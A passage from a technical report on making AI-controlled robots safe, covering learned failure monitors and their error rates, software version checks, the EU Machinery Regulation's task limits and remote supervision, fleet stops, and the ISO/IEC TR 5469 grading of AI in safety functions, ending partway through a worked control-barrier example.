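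Suppose the warehouse robot carries 100 boxes, one per run, and would fail with 10 of them. At the rates in the first row, the detector would catch 6 of the 10 failures and needlessly stop 12 of the 90 runs that would have succeeded. At the rates in the third row, it would catch 9 failures and needlessly stop about 32 runs. At the rates in the last row, it would catch all 10 failures, but the robot would complete only 4 or 5 of the 90 runs that would have succeeded.

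Römer and colleagues prove an upper limit on false alarms, but it holds only for familiar conditions and does not cover the more sensitive threshold. A safety function most needs a limit on missed failures, but they have none because proving one would require examples of failures. The study also judges failure by whether the robot finishes its task, so dropping a block counts as a failure even if it endangers nobody, and stacking every block counts as a success even if the robot hits somebody's hand. A designer would have to label the test runs by hazard instead.

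Developers disagree on how to combine scores. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high, and was tested on six real-robot tasks with about 80 runs per controller. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor called Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in mobile manipulation, but that figure does not show how often Sentinel would stop a robot needlessly. When Römer and colleagues tested one of Sentinel's two parts on their own tasks, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of good runs it left alone was 68%, against 78% for FIPER.

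The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, lead time and the cost of intervening. It also warns that field data can be ambiguous. If a robot stops after an alarm and no accident follows, the alarm may have been false or the stop may have prevented one.

### Does a learned monitor share the weaknesses of what it watches?

FIPER relies on the controller's processing of the camera images. If that processing discards the detail that makes a scene dangerous, neither the controller nor the monitor can use it. This is the main objection to learned monitors, and two experiments support it.

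In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a failure detector that reads the internal values of a robot arm's controller, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They calibrated the detector under ordinary conditions, then tested it with added clutter, new objects and different lighting. They rated it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. With one controller, the detector scored 0.41, while an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Training and calibrating it with deliberately altered scenes and reworded instructions raised its score to 0.54, still below the constant alarm. With another controller, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77.

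Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 landing images. The runway detector made errors on 20.2% of them.

| Monitor | What it reads | Errors caught | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Aircraft position and attitude, from other sensors | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Network features | Internal values of the runway detector | 4.0% | 6.6% |
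| All three | All of these | 9.7% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, equal to 8.2% of all images. Only the monitor that uses network features clearly beat chance on its own.

That changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. Under the strongest noise, the runway detector failed on 81.6% of the images. The network-feature monitor caught only about one in 17 of these errors, so it mostly failed when the detector did. The image statistics monitor rejected every image.

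The noise result is good evidence for simple statistics, but the statistics monitor caught only about one error in six under a medium blur like that of frosted glass.

**Diverse sensors.** In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If learned perception wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go at the wrong moment. They therefore call for different kinds of sensors to check the operating conditions, but did not measure how much this helps. A second sensor has to measure something that changes when the first one fails. In the runway experiment, the position monitor barely beat chance, and it cannot detect noise or fog because these leave the aircraft's position unchanged.

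Conservative thresholds catch more errors. In the strongest fog, the statistics monitor caught 96% of them, but it also needlessly rejected two thirds of all images. This is acceptable where a stop causes few problems and fog is rare. A two-legged robot can fall during a stop, so frequent needless stops add risk. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

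### What a standard would have to fix

The first item is where the border of the operating conditions lies. ISO 34503, a standard on operating conditions for automated road vehicles, calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre or a handover to a user at the border. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that the standard does not directly define this border. A machine that reacts only at the border performs its fallback outside the conditions it was assessed for. A standard should therefore require a margin. If the robot can stop safely on slopes of up to 2°, it might have to react at 1.5°.

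The second item is detection speed. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) rates a monitor by its detection delay and its mean time to a false alarm, and a standard could set limits for both. A monitor that checks ten images a second and flags 1% of the normal ones produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring five flagged images in a row makes false alarms rarer, but it takes half a second, and a robot walking at one metre per second covers half a metre in that time.

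The third item is the fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) rejects the assumption that one fallback suits every situation, because a machine whose perception fails also loses information that the fallback may need. For example, a robot with blinded cameras can stand still but cannot walk to a parking place. Whether a machine should leave its safe state also depends on the situation. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers a car that has stopped in its lane at the limit of its operating conditions. A remote operator must decide whether the car can move slowly to the hard shoulder or whether driving outside those conditions is too risky. A robot that stops on a wet floor needs a rule for the same kind of decision, since walking away means taking more steps on the wet floor.

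Testing has to cover every step from detecting that the machine has left its operating conditions to reaching a minimal risk condition. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes measures such as the share of snowfalls a car fails to detect and the share of triggered manoeuvres that reach a minimal risk condition. If the monitor detects 99% of exits from the operating conditions and 99% of the resulting manoeuvres succeed, about 2% of exits still end without a minimal risk condition.

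### Running only the approved version

The second function is easier to build. Before the motors receive power, a safety controller computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files, and compares it with the one stored at approval. If the two differ, the motors stay off. This is safe even for a two-legged robot, because it is still sitting or hanging in its stand at that point.

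The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects behaviour, including the trained weights, the image processing, the settings and the monitor's thresholds. It cannot show whether the approved software still suits the hardware. For example, the fingerprint stays the same after a technician fits a different camera.

For the warehouse robot, the two functions could look like this:

| Part | Conditions monitor | Version check |
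|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A measured value enters the margin before its limit, or five images in a row are unfamiliar | A fingerprint differs from the approved one |
| Reaction | Stop and remain standing | Keep the motors disabled |
| Safe state | Both feet on the floor, until a supervisor has checked the conditions | Seated or in the stand, without power |
| Response time | 0.5 s to detect, plus the stopping time | Before the motors receive power |
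| Reliability | PL d for the hardware and a maximum share of missed exits | PL d |

A start-up check cannot detect software changes that happen later, while the robot is working. The simplest remedy is to store the weights in memory that the robot cannot write to, and to install updates only while it is parked. Behaviour can still change even if the weights are fixed, because some systems also use stored experiences or documents that change during operation.

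If the manufacturer wants the robot to keep learning, *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) suggests comparing the robot with a range of changes approved in advance. The idea comes from US rules for medical software, under which a manufacturer submits planned changes before making them. The comparison does not settle whether such a robot has "self-evolving behaviour" in the legal sense.

To decide whether an update reopens the assessment, it is better to check which evidence depended on the old version than to judge by the size of the update, because a small change to the weights can alter behaviour in rare situations. After an update to the balance controller, the manufacturer has to measure the stopping time again and recalculate the distance to the light curtain. If the fallback has changed, the stoppability monitor needs retraining. After an update to the person detector, the manufacturer has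 to measure its miss rate again, and any monitor that reads the detector's internal values needs new thresholds. A new colour scheme on the operator's screen normally affects none of this evidence.

### The ARC-2 proposal

Eide and Holt propose ARC-2 as a way to manage compliance throughout a robot's working life. Both work for Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. They describe the approved state as a region B and measure how far the current state S has moved from it:

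Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, taken over all b in B

The distance is zero while the robot stays within the region. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can compute it as a single number, so an operator would track indirect measures of changes in the model, its abilities, its performance and its surroundings.

Slow and sudden changes in a robot's surroundings require different responses. If a warehouse gradually fills with new kinds of shelving, the old approval no longer describes the robot's workplace, so the robot needs recertification or new limits. If a door suddenly opens into an area that nobody has cleared, the robot has to react immediately.

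When a robot's permission is withdrawn, stopping immediately can be unsafe. A robot that is lifting a patient should first slow down and bring the patient into a supported position, then hand over to a person or make a controlled stop. Restrictions take effect automatically, but a person must approve any extension of the robot's permissions. Eide and Holt also argue that weak warning signs should trigger responses that cause little disruption, such as closer supervision, because most such alarms will be false. Such responses would suit detectors like FIPER better than an immediate stop.

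ARC-2 needs work on two points before a designer could use it for a walking robot. Its last resort is a category 0 stop, which would make the robot fall. Eide and Holt also do not settle whether the withdrawal of permission needs a PL or SIL. If the withdrawal fails and a robot keeps walking at full speed in the dark, the risk rises immediately, so in that case the withdrawal is a safety function and needs a PL or SIL.

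Eide and Holt have not tested ARC-2 on a robot, in simulation, or on recorded data. They give no thresholds or error rates, and they call the missing validation the most important gap in their framework. An operator could begin this validation by replaying sensor records from robots in use and counting how often each trigger would have fired.

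## Limiting tasks and supervising from a distance

A robot can do harm even in familiar surroundings and with approved software if somebody gives it the wrong task. A human worker would refuse such a task or ask what it was for, and a foreman on the floor could step in. The warehouse robot needs one function that limits it to assessed tasks and another that lets a supervisor intervene from a different room. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires both in general terms but sets no measurable limits.

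### The wording of the law

The requirements are in Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Section 1.2.1 sets three duties for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year, so that the manufacturer can prove conformity if an authority asks.
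- Correcting the machine to keep it inherently safe must be possible at all times.

Another rule in the same section applies to all machines, including a robot whose controller stopped learning before delivery. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard.

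Section 3.2.4 requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function "where relevant". The European Union defines this function as remote surveillance through a device that delivers information or alerts and accepts limited orders. The surveillance need not be permanent, but the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024), a legal analysis, identifies a practical problem with the task limit. Users often decide what a robot does and where, and they keep changing both. One solution is for the manufacturer to set an outer limit, such as moving boxes of up to 15 kg between listed shelves and conveyors, and for the customer to choose tasks within it. Mahler leaves the details to future standards and notes that the regulation does not specify when a machine needs supervision or how many people should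 provide it.

### Standards that could supply the details

In January 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for new standards on self-evolving machinery and on autonomous mobile machinery "with or without supervisory function". Its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set deadlines in January 2026 and January 2034 but contain no technical requirements for either subject. The standards bodies missed the first deadline for some of the requested work, according to *New Machinery Regulation*, an article by the software vendor IBF Solutions.

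The request also limits what these standards can contain. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard can presume conformity with the law, but the standard may not define legally relevant terms that the regulation leaves undefined. That probably rules out a binding definition of "task" or "self-evolving". The European Commission also forbids making conformity depend on organisational requirements, such as staff competence, so a harmonised standard could specify the supervisor's screen but not the supervisor's training.

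CEN-CENELEC (2025), the two standards bodies that received the request, assigned the supervisory function to standards for individual types of machine, such as those used in construction, farming and mining. ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless trucks, is such a standard, but its draft revision excludes hazards related to the supervisory function and to self-evolving behaviour. BSI's *BS EN ISO 3691-4 ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* and DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) list the same exclusions. If the final text keeps them, truck manufacturers will have to devise both functions themselves.

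The closest standard for limiting the movement space is for farm machinery. *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), part 3 of ISO 18497, gives design principles for keeping autonomous machines from unintentionally leaving their operating zone. For mining machines, ISO 17757 excludes remote control and refers to ISO 15817 instead. But remote control differs from supervision because a supervised machine drives itself.

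The Commission's official guide does not yet explain the task limit either. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapters released in November 2026 cover only two points of section 1.2.1, resistance to outside influences and logs of software versions. The editors were still working on autonomous mobile machines and AI-based safety functions. Existing standards will receive restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A standard can therefore appear on the new list without covering the task limit.

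### Why a task is harder to limit than a space

Existing axis and space limits can keep a fixed arm within its movement space, which is a range of positions. For a walking robot, the designer also has to limit its position on the floor and allow for stopping. If the robot walks at 1 m/s, needs up to 1 m to stop and measures its position to within 20 cm, it has to react at least 1.2 m before the border of its permitted area.

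Tasks have no comparable unit. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid in a care home in 2036 that is told, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The robot walks to the bathroom, puts in the plug and turns on the tap. Water at 40 °C makes a pleasant bath, while water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn within seconds. The robot's movements hardly differ in the two cases. It stays in a permitted room, moves slowly and never touches the resident, so no limit on position, speed or force would stop it from running the hotter bath.

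The right temperature also depends on context. Water at 60 °C may be fine if the tub is for soaking laundry. At 45 °C, one resident would pull a foot out, while another with little feeling in the legs might not notice the heat.

The designer should first try to remove the hazard, as ISO 12100 requires. For example, a mixing valve that limits water to 43 °C protects residents from hot tap water even if the robot misinterprets an instruction. But the robot could still pour boiling water from a kettle into the tub. A general-purpose robot can create the same hazard in many ways, and the designer can block only those that somebody has thought of.

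### Three ways to enforce a task limit

The most predictable way to limit a robot's tasks is to give it a list of permitted skills, each with fixed limits. For example, a warehouse robot might have a box-carrying skill that accepts only listed shelves and conveyors. A learned planner can choose among the skills, but a conventional program checks each request before the robot carries it out. If someone asks the robot for help with bathing, it does nothing because it has no matching skill.

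A list works less well for a robot with many uses, because harmless skills can combine into a harmful task. Filling a tub and helping someone into it may each be acceptable, but together they can scald the person if the water is too hot. With 20 skills, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five, too many to assess individually. The designer can instead attach a condition to each skill, such as requiring a safe water temperature reading before the robot helps anyone into the tub. This method only works if the robot's software requests each skill by name, so that a program can refuse it. A single network that converts images and words directly into joint movements makes no such requests.

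Rules on objects and forces do not depend on how the robot plans. A force sensor can limit the grip, a load cell can reject a box over 15 kg, and a thermometer can check the water temperature. Such rules can have a PFHD because they compare a measured value with a fixed limit. A rule such as "never pick up a knife" is much weaker, because a learned component has to recognise the knife. Suppose the robot picks up 100 objects an hour, one object in 1,000 is a knife, and the robot fails to recognise one knife in 100. It then picks up a knife once every 1,000 hours on average. That rate is 10⁻³ per hour, 1,000 times the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

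The third way is to have a second model check the plan before the robot moves. This model can take into account that the bath is for a resident with little feeling in the legs, which the other two methods would do only if somebody had written a rule for it. But it may make the same mistakes as the planner, and a person who falsely claims that the water is for laundry may mislead both models.

| Method | Effect on the bath | What it misses | Can it have a PFHD? |
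|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted skills | Blocks it unless the list includes baths | Harmful combinations of permitted skills | Yes, for the program that checks the list |
| Rules on objects and forces | Stops the filling above 43 °C | Hazards that nobody wrote a rule for | Yes, if conventional sensors measure the value |
| Second model | Can take the resident's condition into account | An unknown share of harmful plans | For its hardware only |

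The warehouse robot has few tasks, so a task list and measured limits should be enough. A household or care robot would lose most of its value if limited to a short list, so its designer will probably want a judging model as well. The designer should count that model only as extra protection until someone has measured its miss rate.

### Testing a model's judgement

Suppose staff give the robot 20 new instructions per eight-hour shift, and one in 200 would cause harm if the robot carried it out. That is 0.0125 harmful instructions per hour. A model that blocks 95% of them lets through about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over 600 times the PL d limit. To meet the limit, it could miss only one harmful instruction in 12,500. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 37,500 harmful test cases with no misses. The test cases would also have to be representative of the harmful instructions staff give.

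High success rates on ordinary tasks are no substitute for such a test. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that performs 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. That figure does not show how many could injure someone.

To test whether a model uses context, an evaluator can give it the same instruction in two scenes, for example "fill the tub with hot water" once for laundry and once for a resident's bath. The model should pass only if it acts correctly in both. A model that refuses everything may get the harmful scene right, but it fails every pair. A list of obviously harmful requests would not test the use of context.

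Testers should also score what the robot does rather than what it says, since it might say no and still turn on the tap. Sometimes the robot can do better than refuse. For the resident's bath, it could fill the tub to 40 °C and ask a carer to check it. Some trials should split the task into steps that each look harmless, such as turning on the left tap and, ten minutes later, helping the resident into the tub.

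Testers should run the tests in simulation or with a dummy, and report needless refusals separately. If the robot refuses too many harmless tasks, staff will learn to rephrase their requests until it accepts them, and may then get it to accept harmful requests the same way.

### Recording and correction

The recording duty covers software that performs a safety function. If a conventional program checks the skill list, the manufacturer has to record that program's decisions but not necessarily the planner's reasoning. Storing the instruction and the chosen plan also makes sense, because without them an investigator could see that the program released a skill but not why the robot requested it.

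Storage is affordable if the robot does not keep all its video. Ten 1 kB decision records a second take up about 72 GB a year, assuming 250 eight-hour shifts. Continuous video from one camera at 5 Mbit/s would take up 4.5 TB over the same shifts. A compromise is to keep all the decision records for the year, but only the video from the seconds before and after each stop.

Video of staff is personal data, and Mahler points out that EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep it. The Machinery Regulation provides for the records only to prove conformity to authorities, so an injured worker who wants to use them as evidence may struggle to get them.

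The duty to make correction possible "at all times" is less clear. Mahler takes it to mean that people must be able to interrupt or correct the robot's actions. This requires at least a stop that works on the robot itself when the radio link is down. With a skill list, the manufacturer can easily make a lasting correction by deleting an entry. Removing an ability from a trained network usually means retraining the network, then testing whether the ability is gone and whether anything else has changed.

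### What the supervisor sees and may order

The regulation requires a complete and accurate view of the robot's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. For the warehouse robot, this means at least its position on a map, pictures of its surroundings, its posture and load, and the state of its protective devices. A box can block the robot's own cameras, so the aisles need fixed cameras too. Each picture must show how old it is, because a supervisor could otherwise mistake a frozen picture of a walking robot for a live picture of a robot standing still.

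The European Union limits the supervisor's orders to stopping the machine, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state. These orders do not include giving the robot a new task, so instructions need a separate channel that is subject to the task limit. The supervisor also cannot order the robot to ignore a person in its way, because the robot's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even while following remote orders.

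These orders may be available only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede stopping, so this condition can hardly be meant to cover the stop order. Read literally, though, it does, and a supervisor whose screen went dark could not stop the robot. The designer can avoid the conflict by making the robot stop automatically when the picture is lost. If a protective device fails, the supervisor may not move the robot remotely, and someone has to go to it.

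A supervisor with ten robots also needs time to handle each alert. If the robots raise 15 alerts an hour in total and each takes two minutes on average, the supervisor is busy half the time. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of two minutes before the supervisor starts on a new alert.

False alarms can make remote supervision unworkable. The failure detector FIPER, at its least sensitive setting, wrongly flagged 13% of good runs. If each of the ten robots carries 20 boxes an hour, that rate would add about 26 false alarms an hour to the 15 other alerts. If each alert takes two minutes, the supervisor would have 82 minutes of work every hour, so the queue would keep growing. The designer should therefore use measured alert rates to decide how many robots each supervisor handles. The regulation requires that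 the information given to operators not overload them, but sets no numerical limit.

### How far a machine moves before a remote stop works

Assume that the supervisor happens to be watching the right robot when a person steps into its path. The picture reaches the screen after 0.3 s, the supervisor takes 1.5 s to react, and the command takes 0.1 s to reach the robot. The robot then needs one second to stop, during which it covers up to 1 m. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, it travels

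1 m/s × (0.3 + 1.5 + 0.1) s + 1 m = 2.9 m

A person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 4.6 m in those 2.9 seconds. With 1.63 m added for a possible fall, the supervisor would have to notice the danger when the person and the robot are about 9.2 m apart, compared with 5 m for the robot's own detector. A mining truck at 40 km/h would travel 21 m before its brakes began to act.

If the supervisor is dealing with another robot, the delay is much longer. The average alert goes unanswered for two minutes, in which time the robot could walk 120 m. Remote supervision is useful for slower problems, such as a robot that keeps trying to enter a blocked aisle, but it cannot replace person detection. An alert about immediate danger should stop the robot before notifying the supervisor.

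### When the link fails or the whole fleet has to stop

The regulation does not state how long a link may carry no signal before the supervisory function counts as inactive. Surveillance need not be permanent, so the regulation most likely allows the supervisor to look away but requires the device and the link to stay ready. For remote-controlled machines, the European Union requires an automatic stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The manufacturer of a supervised robot can apply the same principle and choose the time limit.

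A short time limit causes more stops, a drawback for a robot that may fall while stopping. If ten robots each lose the link five times a day, they make 12,500 stops in 250 working days. If one stop in 10,000 ends in a fall, the fleet has more than one fall a year from poor radio reception alone. The Siemens test cell allowed 192 ms because its stop command travelled over the radio link. The warehouse robot detects people itself, so its link could perhaps be silent for two seconds. When the link returns, the robot must not start unexpectedly.

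The supervisor also needs a way to stop all ten robots, for example if the latest software version turns out to be dangerous. The regulation requires stop controls to also stop related equipment designed to work with the machine, if it could be dangerous to leave that equipment running. But a remote control unit must affect only the machine in question and identify it clearly. The fleet stop should therefore be a separate button from the controls for individual robots, so that the supervisor can't stop the wrong robot or overlook the other nine.

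Sending a stop message to every robot is not reliable enough. If each robot misses one message in 100, there is about a 10% chance that at least one robot in a fleet of ten keeps walking. It is safer to send all robots a regular message that permits them to continue. The fleet stop button interrupts these messages, and each robot stops when its time limit for receiving the next one expires, even if the radio network has failed. The button has to work independently of the server, because a server fault could keep the messages going. The supervisor's screen should show which robots have confirmed that they are at rest.

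Stopping every robot at once can create hazards, for example if one stops in a fire exit during an evacuation. A second button for each aisle would let the supervisor stop only the robots near a problem. Each robot's stop function determines what it does with a load, but the regulation forbids dropping the load when the link fails.

The two functions could have these specifications:

| Part | Task limit | Remote stop |
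|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request for a skill outside the list, or a load or force above its limit | The supervisor's order, a lost picture, or two seconds without permission |
| Reaction | Do not begin, or stop if the action has already begun | Stop and remain standing |
| Safe state | At rest, until someone gives a permitted task | Both feet on the floor, until someone authorised restarts the robot |
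| Response time | Before the first movement; 0.1 s plus the stopping time for measured limits | 0.1 s after an order or two seconds after the last permission, plus the stopping time |
| Reliability | PL d | PL c, as for an emergency stop |

PL c is enough for the remote stop only because the robot protects the people around it without the supervisor's help.

### Restarting when nobody is at the reset button

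In a conventional cell, whoever presses reset stands outside the danger zone and looks into it first. For every control position, the European Union requires either that the operator can make sure the danger zone is empty or that the control system prevents a start while someone is inside. If neither is possible, a warning signal must come early enough for people to leave or prevent the start.

None of these options fully suits a remote restart. Cameras have blind spots behind shelves and boxes, a learned detector may miss a worker kneeling in front of the robot, and a warning does not help someone who is trapped or unconscious. In the Cruise accident, the car began to pull over while a pedestrian lay underneath it, and remote staff connected only after it had started moving again.

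Who may restart the robot should therefore depend on why it stopped. One possible set of rules is:

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart | Check before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link, with nobody detected nearby | Supervisor | Live pictures from the robot and the aisle, then a warning signal |
| Person in the way | Supervisor, or the robot itself if the risk assessment allows it | The person has left, and no one else is within 5 m |
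| Fleet stop | Supervisor, one robot at a time | The cause is known, and the area around each robot is clear |
| Contact with a person, a fall, or a failed protective device | Someone on site | A look around and underneath the robot |
| Emergency stop pressed on the robot | Someone on site | The person who pressed it agrees, if available |

The regulation permits an automatic restart if it creates no hazard, which is easier to show for a truck behind a fence than for a robot among staff. It also requires that using one control position block all others, except their stop controls. A technician who takes over the robot in the aisle then knows that nobody in the control room can start it, while the supervisor can still stop it.

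## Choosing where the learned component sits relative to the safety functions

A designer who has specified the missing functions still has to decide what will carry them out, and whether a learned component may have a part in that. The answer determines what still protects people when the learned component makes a mistake. There are three basic arrangements:

| Arrangement | Signal path | What has to be independent |
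|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | Cameras → learned controller → safety layer → motors; separate sensors → safety layer | The safety layer's sensors, its computer and its means of stopping the motors |
| Learned safety function | Cameras → learned detector → safety controller → motors | The detector from the controller that moves the machine, and any second channel from the first |
| Performance only | Cameras → learned planner → conventional controller → motors; separate sensors → safety functions → motors | The safety functions from everything the planner sends |

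### What each arrangement demands

An outer safety layer suits a fixed arm that sorts parcels under a learned controller. If someone steps into a scanner's zone, a safety controller opens two contactors and the arm loses power, whatever the learned controller is commanding. To check that the stop is independent of the learned controller, the designer can assume that the learned controller sends the worst possible commands and ask whether the stop still works.

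The warehouse robot fails this check. Its safety controller can send a stop command, but the trained balance controller has to carry it out, so the trained controller is part of the safety function. To get a real outer layer, the designer has to give the robot a stable wheeled base, set aside a zone large enough for it to fall in when the power is cut, or add a second balance controller with hand-written rules. The hand-written controller would also need evidence that it works, but engineers could at least review its rules.

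How a learned detector connects to a safety function matters as much as its error rate. Suppose a scanner stops a robot arm for ten people and 20 vehicles an hour, and the designer adds a camera with a learned detector. If the camera can only trigger additional stops, its misses don't reduce the scanner's protection. If the camera can also cancel the scanner's stop when it recognises a vehicle, mistaking one person in 1,000 for a vehicle keeps the arm moving towards somebody once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the PL d limit.

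A component that only improves performance must not be able to weaken the safety functions. For example, a planner that predicts a pallet will arrive must not be able to mute the scanner. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system in which a learned model predicts how hydrogen spreads and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic.

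Even a planner that is kept separate from the safety functions can affect safety by changing the number of demands on them. If a new version of the route planner sends a warehouse robot down the corridor that leads to the canteen, and the robot meets 100 people an hour instead of ten, dangerous misses rise tenfold even though the person detector hasn't changed. The designer should therefore calculate the hourly rate of misses for the busiest route the planner can choose.

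### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades the use of AI

The main international guidance on these choices is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and AI used as a tool for developing safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

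TR 5469 grades each application on two scales. One of them, the usage level, describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples in the table apply the definitions to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The balance controller that carries out the stop |
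| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | A network that looks for wear in the sensor signals |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no such decisions | A tool that suggests test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The route planner |
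| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A label reader on a separate computer |

Level C includes AI that changes how often a safety function has to act. It also includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical, such as the camera that can only trigger additional stops. But if the designer relies on that camera to protect a kneeling worker whom the scanner cannot detect, the camera moves up to A1.

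The hydrogen study puts its prediction model at level D. That fits how the shutdown works, since it does not use the prediction. But if a reassuring forecast leads operators to leave a leak alone for longer, the shutdown may be needed more often, and level C would fit better.

The other scale is the technology class. In class I, developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. A curve fitted to measured stopping distances might qualify, because engineers understand the physics behind it. In class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. In class III, no known methods can cover the rest. Software libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

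| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

Only AI at level D may keep learning during operation. At every other level, learning has to end before the machine goes into use.

For the balance controller, the border between classes II and III matters most. That border depends on which verification methods are available, so the same network could move to class II when somebody publishes a suitable one. Two assessors could disagree about whether a method is good enough. The grading also does not specify how much evidence each performance level needs. The testing company Nemko lists the lack of specific SIL mappings for AI among the report's limitations.

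TR 5469 also describes three protective architectures. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (2022), a presentation on the draft by Egawa and Mariani, explains when each applies. If a conventional back-up function exists, a monitor can switch to it when the AI becomes unsafe. If the designer knows which actions are safe, a supervisor can restrict the AI to those. If neither condition holds, the designer needs several learned components and a voter to combine their outputs. These components are less likely to make the same errors if different teams build them with different training data, labelling rules and sensors.

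A monitor can also be a learned component, but then the designer has to justify its independence from the component it monitors. TR 5469 also recommends designing the architecture to tolerate failures rather than relying on better AI alone.

### What TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508 would add

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, so designers must assemble the additional requirements for class II themselves. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, should supply them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, part 1 contains requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use with existing functional safety standards. It keeps the three uses of AI and adds verification to the tasks for which developers may use AI as a tool. Part 2 provides guidance. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* names a joint working group of AI and functional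 safety specialists as the specification's developer.

Part 3 will contain worked examples, which matter to designers because machinery has so few. ISO/IEC closed comments on its committee draft on 11 April 2026. Further drafting and voting normally follow, so designers cannot yet claim conformity with a finished specification.

The third edition of IEC 61508 would refer to the new specification. The draft of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies directly to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440, but not to class III software. According to a note in the draft, the concept of SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class.

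A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer that runs a class III network, although the rating would not cover the network's decisions. A buyer should ask which part of the chain has the rating.

The draft also shows why class II needs agreed requirements. According to the draft, nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, such as design errors. A manufacturer may still claim the target failure rate after meeting all the requirements in the standard. Decades of experience support accepting such claims for conventional software. TS 22440 would have to provide requirements for learned software that deserve the same confidence.

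IEC says voting on part 1 closes on 13 November 2026 and still lists the edition as in development. It registered the final text of part 3, which covers software, on 1 June. If the new edition appears before TS 22440, it will cover class II software, but the additional requirements will not yet be available. Machine builders may have to wait longer because they mostly use ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which have their own revision schedules.

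### Changing an unsafe command as little as possible

An outer layer can correct the learned controller's commands instead of stopping the machine. A control barrier function is a way to calculate the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe.

As an example, a wheeled robot drives towards a fixed rack at speed v. The distance to the rack is d, the brakes can reliably achieve a deceleration of b = 2 m/s², and the robot should stop at least 0.5 m from the rack. Its reserve is the distance left over after full braking:

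h = d − 0.5 − v² / (2b)

The robot is in the safe set as long as h is at least zero. To keep it there, the layer limits how quickly the reserve may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The designer chooses α, here 1 per second. When the reserve is large, it may shrink quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not shrink any further. For a moving robot with acceleration u, the reserve changes at a rate of −v − v × u / b, which gives a limit on the acceleration:

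u ≤ b × (α × h / v − 1)

The layer passes on the permitted acceleration closest to the one the learned controller requested. In one dimension, that is the smaller of the requested acceleration and the limit. The table shows four separate situations, all at 2 m/s with the controller requesting +0.5 m/s².

| Distance to the rack | Reserve h | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration passed to the motors |
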